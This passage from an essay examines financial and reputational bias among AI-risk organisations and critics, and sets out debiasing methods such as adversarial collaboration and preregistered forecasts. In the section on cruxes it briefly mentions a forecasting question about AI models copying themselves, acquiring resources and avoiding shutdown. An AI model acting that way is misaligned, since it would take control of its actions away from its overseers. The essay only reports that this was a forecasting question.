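The salary figures are accurate. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 2024 pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. Both earned more than is usual in the field. Among the salaries above $100,000 that AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits reported in their tax filings, the most common level in 2023 was about $178,000, according to *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*.

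Yudkowsky's pay tripled just after MIRI had turned from technical research to warning the public, and that timing also looks bad at first. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a compilation of tax filings, lists his pay as $103,120 in 2014, $188,233 in 2022 and $573,477 in 2023. MIRI reports that its board compared salaries across the industry before setting pay, and that members with a conflict of interest stayed out of the discussion and the vote.

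But frightened donors did not pay for the raise, at least at first. MIRI received $1.2 million in contributions in 2023 and only $595,907 in 2024, slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. It spent more than $6.5 million each year and covered the difference mostly from savings. Its net assets fell from $19.7 million to $15.2 million in 2024, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* explains that MIRI put off a fundraiser planned for that year because it still had just over two years of reserves.

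The warnings have since brought in money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a campaign in December 2025, short of the $6 million goal, followed by $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Together these would cover about two and a half years of spending at the 2024 rate. MIRI's leaders therefore have more to lose by changing their minds now than when they formed their views.

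### What MIRI's defenders reply

The first reply is that the beliefs came before the money. Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build advanced AI as fast as possible. By his account, he realized in 2001 that making it safe might be a separate problem, and told the main backer, who had been funding him to build it quickly. He then worked for two decades on fairly modest pay. This is good evidence that money didn't produce his view. Critics reply that his core beliefs date from about 2005 and haven't changed despite the success of deep learning, which few people expected then, but that is a complaint about stubbornness rather than greed.

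Defenders also argue that better-paid work is available. Soares was an engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI and could probably return to the industry. One defender put starting salaries for researchers on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, at $310,000 to $460,000 before equity. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to judge because few employers advertise for someone with his background, though as a bestselling author he has other ways to earn a living.

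The third reply is that MIRI changed course to its own disadvantage. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus until about 2022. Yudkowsky then said publicly that research on making AI safe, including MIRI's own, would not finish in time. The institute ranked policy and communications above research in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI was speaking against its own interest when it announced that its main work would probably fail.

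Yudkowsky infers from these two changes that he could survive a third. But both changes were toward greater alarm, and critics charge that MIRI could not survive a change toward reassurance, which it has never made. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to change his mind freely. The gift reduces the financial pressure but not the embarrassment of admitting to everyone he knows that he had been wrong for 20 years.

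Salaries therefore explain little about why MIRI's leaders believe what they do, but this doesn't make their beliefs strong evidence that they are right. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster whatever course deep learning took should treat his prediction as almost no evidence either way, and judge his arguments instead.

### Groups that campaign for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is larger than MIRI. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists its 2024 revenue as $21.3 million and its spending as $17.4 million. Its recommendation exactly matches its conduct, because its work is campaigning. However, its concern about AI and much of its money predate the current boom. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds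 of millions of dollars in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

A group campaigning for a pause needs it to be true both that the danger is great and that a pause would reduce it. The second claim deserves more suspicion because the group has every reason to make a pause sound more achievable than it is, even though it could admit that a pause would be hard to verify and still raise money to solve that problem. The institute therefore deserves credit for the fact that two of its staff coauthored Roussel and colleagues' cautious assessment of a moratorium's prospects. Pause groups have been less ready to say which results would persuade them to stop campaigning, a gap they share with Anthropic.

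### Meta and open models

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an open letter arguing that open-source AI, by which he meant models with open weights, should be safer than the alternatives because outsiders can examine it and large institutions can use it to keep smaller bad actors in check. He also said openly that this suited Meta, because the company didn't depend on selling access to its models and so giving them away "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

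Meta's policy then changed several times:

- In July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."
- In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept its weights private.
- In August 2026, Zuckerberg again championed open models. Meta released the weights of some small models and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model.
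- In September, Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. It had not decided whether to publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- In October, it published the weights of the promised model under the name Muse Spark Open.

These changes followed Meta's commercial position fairly closely. By mid-2025 the company was spending heavily to catch up, including on a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI (Fortune, 2025), and a company that hopes to lead has more reason to keep its best work private. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggests that the return to openness may be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg's original reason for giving models away has also weakened, since his August 2026 letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, describes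 free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power.

The safety argument changed too. In 2024 it was about publishing weights. The 2026 letter calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and contrasts an imagined world in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer with one in which everybody does. That is an argument for giving everyone access, which Meta can do through its own apps without publishing weights. The new argument is more convenient for Meta than the old one because Meta can make it whether or not it publishes the weights of its next model.

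Judged on its merits, the argument is strongest for computer security, where defenders can find and fix flaws with the same model attackers use. It is weaker for biological weapons, because giving everyone access to expert knowledge of biology doesn't vaccinate them. Zuckerberg treats that risk separately and recommends humility, since there are few precedents.

Meta can also offer a defense that doesn't depend on its finances. Zuckerberg said in 2024, before any of these changes, that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it became irresponsible. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the open version received extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. The danger from one more open model also depends on what people can already download. Lambert (2026),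 in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any Western open model before that week's releases. If so, Meta's model gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models, which seems to go against Meta's interest because such restrictions would hurt the main competitors of Meta's own open models. He may fear that the restrictions would lead to limits on American open models too. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he has also promised that an independent board will have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases. If the board ever blocks a profitable release, that will be better evidence than either letter.

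### Academics who think AI is ordinary

Skeptics of AI risk seldom have a financial stake in the outcome, but some have built a reputation on their skepticism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will take decades because organizations change slowly. They renamed their newsletter after the thesis and began turning the essay into a book. If AI transformed the economy within five years, Narayanan would keep his professorship, but both would lose some of their reputation for recognizing hype.

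Narayanan was a skeptic before ChatGPT, but his well-known 2019 lecture on AI "snake oil" was mainly about software that is supposed to predict things like which job applicants will do well. Being right about that software doesn't show that he is right about language models, and an auditor should date the two claims separately.

The thesis is also hard to refute with the most visible evidence. The rapid advance in mathematics that changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind shows what AI can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about how quickly people use it. The distinction is legitimate, and OpenAI's complaint that customers leave most of its models' abilities unused partly supports their claim. But they should say how fast adoption would have to be for them to give up the thesis.

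Kapoor is a skeptic, but he has reported results that don't help his side. In December 2025 he announced that an Anthropic model had effectively solved CORE-Bench, a test he and his colleagues built to measure whether AI can reproduce published research.

### Evaluators and funders

An organization that tests AI models has two conflicting interests. It needs companies to give it access, which is a reason to be lenient. It also needs donors and governments to think that testing matters, which is a reason to find something alarming. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could please everyone it depends on by being gentle about a particular company's conduct while raising alarm about AI in general.

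METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still decide which evaluators to invite back. The best evidence of METR's independence is an experiment it published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. At the time, the result was awkward for the companies selling those tools, which have since improved a great deal, and for METR, whose importance grows as AI becomes more powerful.

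People who fund AI safety often have investments in AI. Moskovitz, the main donor behind the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who led its first large funding round. Tallinn also provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave MIRI $1.6 million in matching funds for its 2025 campaign. Grantees may hesitate to criticize a company their funder has invested in, even if the funder never asks them to hold back. Safety groups may also receive some of the wealth that Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away, in which case they would benefit whenever Anthropic's share price rises.

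Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is hard to explain as self-interest. If governments halted the race to superintelligence, as MIRI wants, an investment in Anthropic could lose much of its value. The gift shows that Coefficient Giving's main donor will fund criticism that could cost AI investors a great deal, though it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving judges Anthropic fairly.

### Is the bias symmetrical?

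Some people conclude from cases like these that accusations of bias are useless. They argue that if people on both sides earn their living from their conclusions, it is unfair to accuse only one side, and everyone should discuss the evidence instead. Others reply that the comparison is misleading because the companies have so much more at stake. The available figures support this reply where the stakes are financial.

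| Sum | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's pay from MIRI, 2024 | 0.6 |
| MIRI's spending, 2024 | 6.5 |
| METR's revenue, 2024 | 13.6 |
| Future of Life Institute's revenue, 2024 | 21.3 |
| Meta's deal with Scale AI, 2025 | 14,300 |
| Meta's advertising revenue in one quarter | 59,360 |
| Anthropic's value to investors, earlier in 2026 | 380,000 |

The advertising figure comes from PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. At that rate, Meta takes in as much in about 15 minutes as MIRI spends in a year.

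A person's stake in a view is the difference between what they can expect to earn by keeping it and by abandoning it, which an organization's budget does not measure. If Yudkowsky could earn $400,000 a year elsewhere, his stake would be about $200,000 a year, or $2 million over a decade. An Anthropic employee who owned one ten-thousandth of the company at the valuation in the table would have $38 million in shares, and would lose $19 million if a slowdown halved the price. On these invented but reasonable numbers, the employee's stake is nearly ten times as large as Yudkowsky's, and a founder's would be far larger.

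Money also affects how widely a biased claim spreads. MIRI reported spending $56,933 on lobbying in 2024. The political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025 raised over $100 million. Even if both sides were equally biased, the public would hear much more of the better-funded side's bias.

Under the symmetry argument, no side deserves an exemption. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between the sides or that their biases cancel. If a company says the risk is 1 percent and a campaigner says 90, both having an interest is no reason to settle on 45.

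### Why the size of the stake is a poor guide

Bias need not grow in proportion to the money at stake. Someone with no savings may feel more pressure from a $200,000 salary than a billionaire does from a billion dollars in shares. Defenders of MIRI sometimes suggest that pay stops mattering above a comfortable level. If that is true, money shouldn't bias Altman, Amodei or Musk either, since all three are far above that level.

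Public argument also rarely affects the arguer's own finances. A cofounder of Mechanize has made this point in his own defense, comparing himself to billionaires who vote for higher taxes. If a law would be worth $10 million to an engineer, and the engineer's essay raises its chance of passing by 1 in 100,000, the essay is worth $100 to the engineer. Colleagues will react to the essay within the hour, so their opinion matters more. This defense works for engineers and bloggers but not for a chief executive whose testimony could decide whether the law passes.

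Friendship and reputation can therefore influence judgment where money does not. The law students in Spamann's experiment favored their assigned side without being paid for it. In AI, developers, critics and funders belong to the same small circle. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It disclosed that its leader, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A comparison of budgets would miss both ties, though either could make it hard to conclude that a friend's project was dangerous. The disclosure at least let readers take them into account.

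Looking only at money makes the companies' bias easier to find than their critics'. It is better to ask what each person would lose by changing their mind, including friends, status and the sense of having spent their life well. For Yudkowsky, Narayanan and many safety researchers at AI companies, those losses could matter more than salary.

The table gives the strongest evidence against a motivated reading in each case.

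| Institution | Claim | Interest | Strongest evidence against a motivated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence would probably kill everyone | Donations, salaries, 20 years of reputation | Its leaders held the view for two decades on modest pay, and said that their own research program would not succeed in time |
| Future of Life Institute | Governments should ban superintelligence | Donations and a purpose | Two of its staff coauthored a paper conceding that conditions for a moratorium look limited |
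| Meta | Spreading AI widely makes it safer | Advertising, developers' loyalty, lighter rules | Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on the Chinese open models that compete with Meta's |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is a normal technology | Reputation, a newsletter and a book | Kapoor announced that AI had effectively solved his own group's test |
| METR | Frontier AI needs outside evaluation | Access to companies, donations, demand for its tests | It published a result that was awkward for AI companies and for itself |
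| Coefficient Giving and its main donor | Philanthropy can make AI safer | Investment in Anthropic and personal ties to its leaders | Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, whose goals threaten the value of AI investments |

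## Arguing the other side, alone and with an opponent

In experiments, telling people to imagine the evidence pointing the other way has often reduced their bias. Resolving to be fair has done very little, though it is what people usually do when they worry that their job is biasing them.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the two approaches in people with strong views for or against the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. In an earlier experiment of this kind, both camps had become more extreme whichever evidence they read. This time the researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result.

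According to Tom Stafford's *How to get people to overcome their bias*, the people who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. The people who imagined the opposite result did not favor studies that agreed with them, and their views didn't become more extreme. Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite similarly helped when people tested their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments together had 150 participants.

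Stafford concludes that the participants already wanted the truth and only lacked a method. The result also fits Kunda's account, in which a motive steers the search for reasons, since imagining the opposite result prompts people to look for reasons on the other side. For example, an analyst at an AI company who reads that a moratorium failed can ask what she would have said about the study if it had reported a success. If she would have objected that three cases are too few to prove anything, the same objection applies to the failure it did report.

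Nobody's income depended on the death penalty studies, but the business students whom Babcock and colleagues assigned to opposite sides of a dispute over a motorcycle accident had something to gain. Before some of the students listed the weaknesses of their own case, they read a short warning that disputants often overlook such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's ruling.

| | Ordinary procedure | After listing weaknesses |
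|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 (35%) | 1 (4%) |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The difference was large, though the experiment was small. The students didn't show their lists to the other side or to the judge, so they had no tactical reason to hide a weakness. Before a policy team approves a paper against a pause, each member could likewise write down privately where the argument is weakest.

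### Why it may not work on executives

Later studies are less encouraging for people with a real stake. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, randomly assigned 468 law students to one side of a personal injury case and asked half of them to list its weaknesses. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would decide, even among students who strongly disliked ambiguity, a trait that made the bias worse. But it didn't reduce the bias in their opinions about what settlement would be fair.

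Strategic arguments about AI contain both predictions and judgments about fairness. Listing an argument's weaknesses may improve a prediction such as "A pause would lead to a sudden jump in capability." But "Companies should be free to keep training" is closer to an opinion about fairness, and may stay as biased as before even after the weaknesses are listed.

Stark and Milyavsky also report that the exercise failed when researchers tried it with practicing lawyers in real cases. The researchers suspected that the lawyers resisted because they were more invested in the outcome. Mondaq's *Do Lawyers Experience Unconscious Bias in Evaluating Client Positions* reports that another researcher, Jeklic, also found lawyers' bias resistant to such methods. An AI executive's position is more like that of a lawyer with a client than that of a student with a practice file.

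Arguing the other side can make someone's judgment more moderate without making it more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) explains that people who have to consider two possibilities may simply split the difference. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 percent confidence that a certain pause would fail. An analyst who considers the opposite and drops from 95 to 60 percent looks less biased but is less accurate. The exercise can also have a small and inconsistent effect. In an experiment on how buyers rate suppliers, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reports improvements of about a third of a standard deviation on some ratings and none on others.

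People are also poor at thinking of objections they don't believe. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared asking people to write three counterarguments with giving them three. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) reports that supplying counterarguments worked better than an older technique of having people explain both possible results before reading the evidence. These experiments dealt with false information that researchers had retracted, not careers, but they suggest a reason to involve a real opponent, who already has the objections.

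### The ideological Turing test

People can write a caricature of an opponent's view and believe they have described it fairly. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test as a way to check. He wanted to test claims like Paul Krugman's that liberals could explain conservative views better than conservatives could explain liberal ones. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a written conversation. In Caplan's version, a participant answers questions as if they held a view they reject, alongside people who really hold it. Judges who hold the view then try to identify the impostor.

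Suppose a strategist at OpenAI writes a case for pausing AI development, and a campaigner who wants a pause writes another. Twenty other campaigners read both and guess which one the strategist wrote. If they can't tell, about 10 will guess correctly. Luck alone would produce 15 or more correct guesses only about 2 percent of the time, so if that many are correct, the strategist has probably missed something.

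A strategist posing as a critic of the overhang claim would probably give herself away if she wrote that computing power won't accumulate during a pause. Many critics accept that it will, but dispute that the catch-up afterward would do net harm.

Passing the test shows that a person understands a view, but they may still reject it because rejecting it suits them. Spamann points out that American law schools heavily emphasize how far legal arguments can support either side, yet the law students in that experiment still favored the side they had drawn. Participants also have to write without a chatbot, which can produce a fluent case for almost any position.

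### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together after agreeing on questions or tests that could show who is right. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the parties. Each should hold their view firmly and have the respect of others who share it, because otherwise their own side can disown the result. A neutral moderator helps to keep the discussion civil.
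2. Agree on the question, in words that both sides accept, with a date and a measure.
3. Look for cruxes, meaning smaller questions whose answers would change at least one side's view of the main question.
4. Fix in advance what each outcome would mean. Before anyone knows the answer to a crux, each party writes down what they would conclude from a yes and from a no.
5. Publish jointly, including whatever the parties still dispute.

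The fourth step is the main protection against motivated reasoning, because people find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result after signing a statement that it would lower their confidence from 70 to 55 percent.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's project

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI, bringing together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). In a forecasting tournament the year before, the skeptics had all put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute found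 them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population or economy stayed very low for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks with someone from the other group. In the calls, each person had to summarize the other's view before the two looked for cruxes together. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when forum discussions became combative. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

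| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses people at over 95 percent of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
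| Chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The estimates hardly changed, and arguments caused only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They would have noticed that without the project. Not counting one skeptic who corrected a typing error, five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

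The last three rows show where the groups agreed and disagreed. Both expected very capable AI this century and thought that AI could well do terrible harm eventually. They disagreed about how soon that harm could come and whether AI could kill nearly everyone within a few decades. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

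Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, both groups described each other's main arguments fairly well. Nobody had to guess who had written which summary, so this wasn't an ideological Turing test, and a strict judge might have caught two mistakes. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out one of the concerned group's own arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics also stressed the argument that even an unlikely disaster calls for caution much more than the concerned group did.

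### Which cruxes mattered

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25 percent likely, and the median skeptic 1 percent. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. If it didn't, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 percent to about 23 percent.

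Several popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning that the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year through 2030, or that the government would require testing before AI systems were deployed. A theoretical solution to AI alignment would cut the median concerned estimate to 2 percent but leave the median skeptic's unchanged.

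If an enforced international pause of at least six months happened, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 9 percent and the skeptics' would barely change. Most participants seem to have been estimating how dangerous a world with such a pause would be, and governments that could agree on one would probably handle AI better in other ways too. So the drop doesn't show that the concerned group thought the pause itself would prevent more than half of the danger.

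Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from a large rise in superforecasters' risk estimates, and the concerned group from a large fall in those of well-known alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to have found good reasons for changing their minds. But people who mainly wanted to stay in agreement with their friends would give the same answers.

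### How to calculate what a crux is worth

A crux that would greatly change a person's estimate can still be nearly useless if it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's value of information, which combines how likely each answer is with how far it would move the estimate.

In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show the abilities in the METR question by 2030. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

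The size of each change depends on the old estimate q and the new estimate p, using logarithms to base 10:

size of change = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For Alice, a yes counts as a change of 0.0080 and a no as a change of 0.0027. Weighting them by their probabilities gives

value of information = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

To put that number in context, the researchers compared it with the most that Alice could learn from any question. An infallible oracle's answer about whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale. The crux is worth about 2 percent of that, which made it one of the better cruxes for the concerned group. The scale uses logarithms because simple subtraction would give so little weight to a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent that skeptics would never seem to learn anything.

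The researchers identified the most valuable question for each participant. Its median value was 5 percent of the oracle's for the concerned group and nearly 10 percent for the skeptics. Most of what would settle the dispute will become known only after 2030, or depends on questions that nobody thought of.

A second measure is whether resolving a crux would bring two people closer to agreement. A skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If METR found nothing, Yael would go down to 19.4 percent and they would disagree less. Blake gave a positive finding a 15 percent chance, and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. If we assume a compromise chance of about 22 percent, the expected gap between them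 shrinks by only about one percentage point, or 5 percent of their disagreement.

Even that small gain exists only because the compromise gives some weight to Blake's view that METR will probably find nothing. By Yael's own probabilities, the gap would not be expected to shrink, because a consistent person can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction.

### Belief is not the same as employment

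The institute grouped participants by belief rather than employer, so the project can't show whether working for an AI company, or for a group that campaigns against one, keeps people from changing their minds. Readers can't regroup them by employer, because the researchers used aliases to protect participants' anonymity. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the work as an exploration of the method's limits. The missing comparison by employer is one such limit, and avoiding it would have required a different design.

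The lack of movement doesn't by itself show bias, because someone who has already heard the best arguments on both sides has little reason to change their view when they hear them again. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible cause, along with differences in worldview that people find hard to put into words.

One commenter on the institute's summary argued that the two sides' motives were unequal. If the concerned participants are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 to 2 percent. The point about status is fair, but superforecasters may also take pride in not being carried away by dramatic stories. The project wasn't designed to measure either motive.

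### Happiness, consciousness and a joint statement on AI

Adversarial collaboration has worked better on some questions in other fields. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. The two sides reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In 2023 they reported that happiness leveled off at around $100,000 for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people but kept rising for most others. Kahneman's earlier questions had measured misery well but had not distinguished well between happy and very happy people.

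In a larger collaboration, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and independent laboratories tested 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but both now have specific failures to explain. More recently, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in this kind of collaboration to address a dispute among psychologists.

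The income dispute was easier to resolve than the one about AI because the data already existed and both sides accepted them, whereas no one has data on a catastrophe in 2100. Disputes about strategy fall in between, since they often depend on facts about chips, spending or past delays that someone could look up.

In November 2025 two opposing groups of AI forecasters took a less formal approach, setting out what they agreed on in a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had cowritten *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*.

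Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that researchers hadn't solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should be more transparent. They thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

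The first two points show that part of the public quarrel was about timing and definitions. The policy points are more useful to a government because it can act on them without first deciding which group is right. Support for transparency from people who disagree so much about the future is also better evidence than support from either group alone.

But the statement wasn't a full adversarial collaboration, because neither side committed to changing its forecast if a particular event happened. Readers therefore can't use it later to judge which side reasoned better. No one signed on behalf of a company that builds frontier models, either. The signatories gave up little by agreeing on transparency, since the rules would mostly bind others.

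### A design for the overhang claim

A collaboration between a company strategist and an outside critic could examine institutional interest more directly. Suppose a strategist at OpenAI believes a pause would lead to a dangerous jump, and a critic with no financial stake in AI doubts it. Someone other than OpenAI chooses the critic, and a moderator whom neither side pays runs the sessions.

They first need a question narrower than whether pauses are bad. They could ask whether, if governments banned larger training runs for two years but left chip production alone, the largest run a year after the ban ended would be more than eight times the size of the largest before it. If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, resuming the old pace would give a fourfold increase, and catching up completely would give a 64-fold increase. A threshold of eight separates a modest acceleration from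 none. Whether a jump would do net harm is a different question, so they record their answers to it separately.

Governments may never impose such a ban, so the pair need a crux they can check now. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would be a poor choice because, at fourfold growth a year, six weeks builds up an overhang of only about 17 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. OpenAI's history is more promising because the company reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its records could show whether the size of its largest run returned to the old trend within a year of the company solving the problem.

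Before anyone opens the records, both write down their estimates. The numbers here are invented.

| | Strategist | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ban would lead to a more than eightfold increase | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Chance that the records show a return to trend within a year | 60% | 30% | |
| First estimate, if the records do show it | 80% | 46% | 34 points |
| First estimate, if they don't | 55% | 16% | 39 points |

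This question is a good crux because the strategist and the critic would move closer together whatever the records show. It is about 6 percent as informative to the strategist as an oracle's answer would be, and 8 percent to the critic, which roughly matches the best questions in the institute's project. Most of the disagreement would remain, partly because one company's delay differs from a ban on everyone. During OpenAI's delay, rivals kept buying chips and publishing research.

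If the strategist already knows what the records contain, her 60 percent is a pretense. The moderator should ask her at the start and, if she does know, find a colleague who hasn't seen them or choose another crux. Each party also writes the other's case, and people who hold that view judge whether it could pass as the work of someone who shares it. The company agrees beforehand that the joint report will be published whatever the result, with exact figures removed only where they would reveal trade secrets.

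One pair can't show whether employment affects judgment, because the strategist might just be stubborn. The organizers could recruit several strategists and match each with someone outside the industry who starts from the same estimates and sees the same records. If the strategists consistently changed their estimates less than the outsiders did when the evidence went against their companies, but just as much when it favored them, their interests would be a likely cause.

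### Signs that it is failing

If the strategist starts at 70 percent and says she would go to 80 if the records show a catch-up and 75 if they don't, she has made a mistake, because her current estimate has to lie between the two. Someone who expects to become more confident whatever the records show isn't treating them as evidence. The moderator should point this out before anyone opens the records, while the strategist can still correct it without embarrassment.

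It is also a bad sign if the parties accept only cruxes that are very unlikely or decades away, because then neither risks having to change position. The same is true if each would be persuaded only by their own colleagues. Disputes over definitions are useful in the first week, but if they begin after an unwelcome result, somebody is probably trying to avoid accepting it.

Easy agreement is also suspect. If the strategist and the critic both end near 50 percent but can't name the fact that moved them, they may have compromised out of politeness. If their joint report contains only what both had already said in public, they haven't tested anything. And if the company replaces its strategist just after she concedes a point, readers learn more about the company's interest from that than they could have from the collaboration.

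## Forecasts registered in advance

A preregistered forecast is a dated prediction published with its scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. An organization can publish one on its own, whereas an adversarial collaboration needs a willing opponent.

After an event, people can usually find a way to claim they were right. Suppose a lobbyist warns in January that a safety law will "devastate" AI startups. In December the lobbyist can point to one startup that closed, or explain that the damage takes longer. If the lobbyist had instead forecast that investment in AI startups would fall by at least 20 percent that year, according to a named database, the lobbyist might be just as biased but could not decide what the claim meant after seeing what happened. Publishing the forecast may also improve it, since people in the experiments Kunda reviewed thought more carefully when they expected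 to justify their judgments.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has tried advance registration on a large scale. A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and researchers who can pick the main one afterward have many chances to find a success. A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name their main outcome in advance.

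Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

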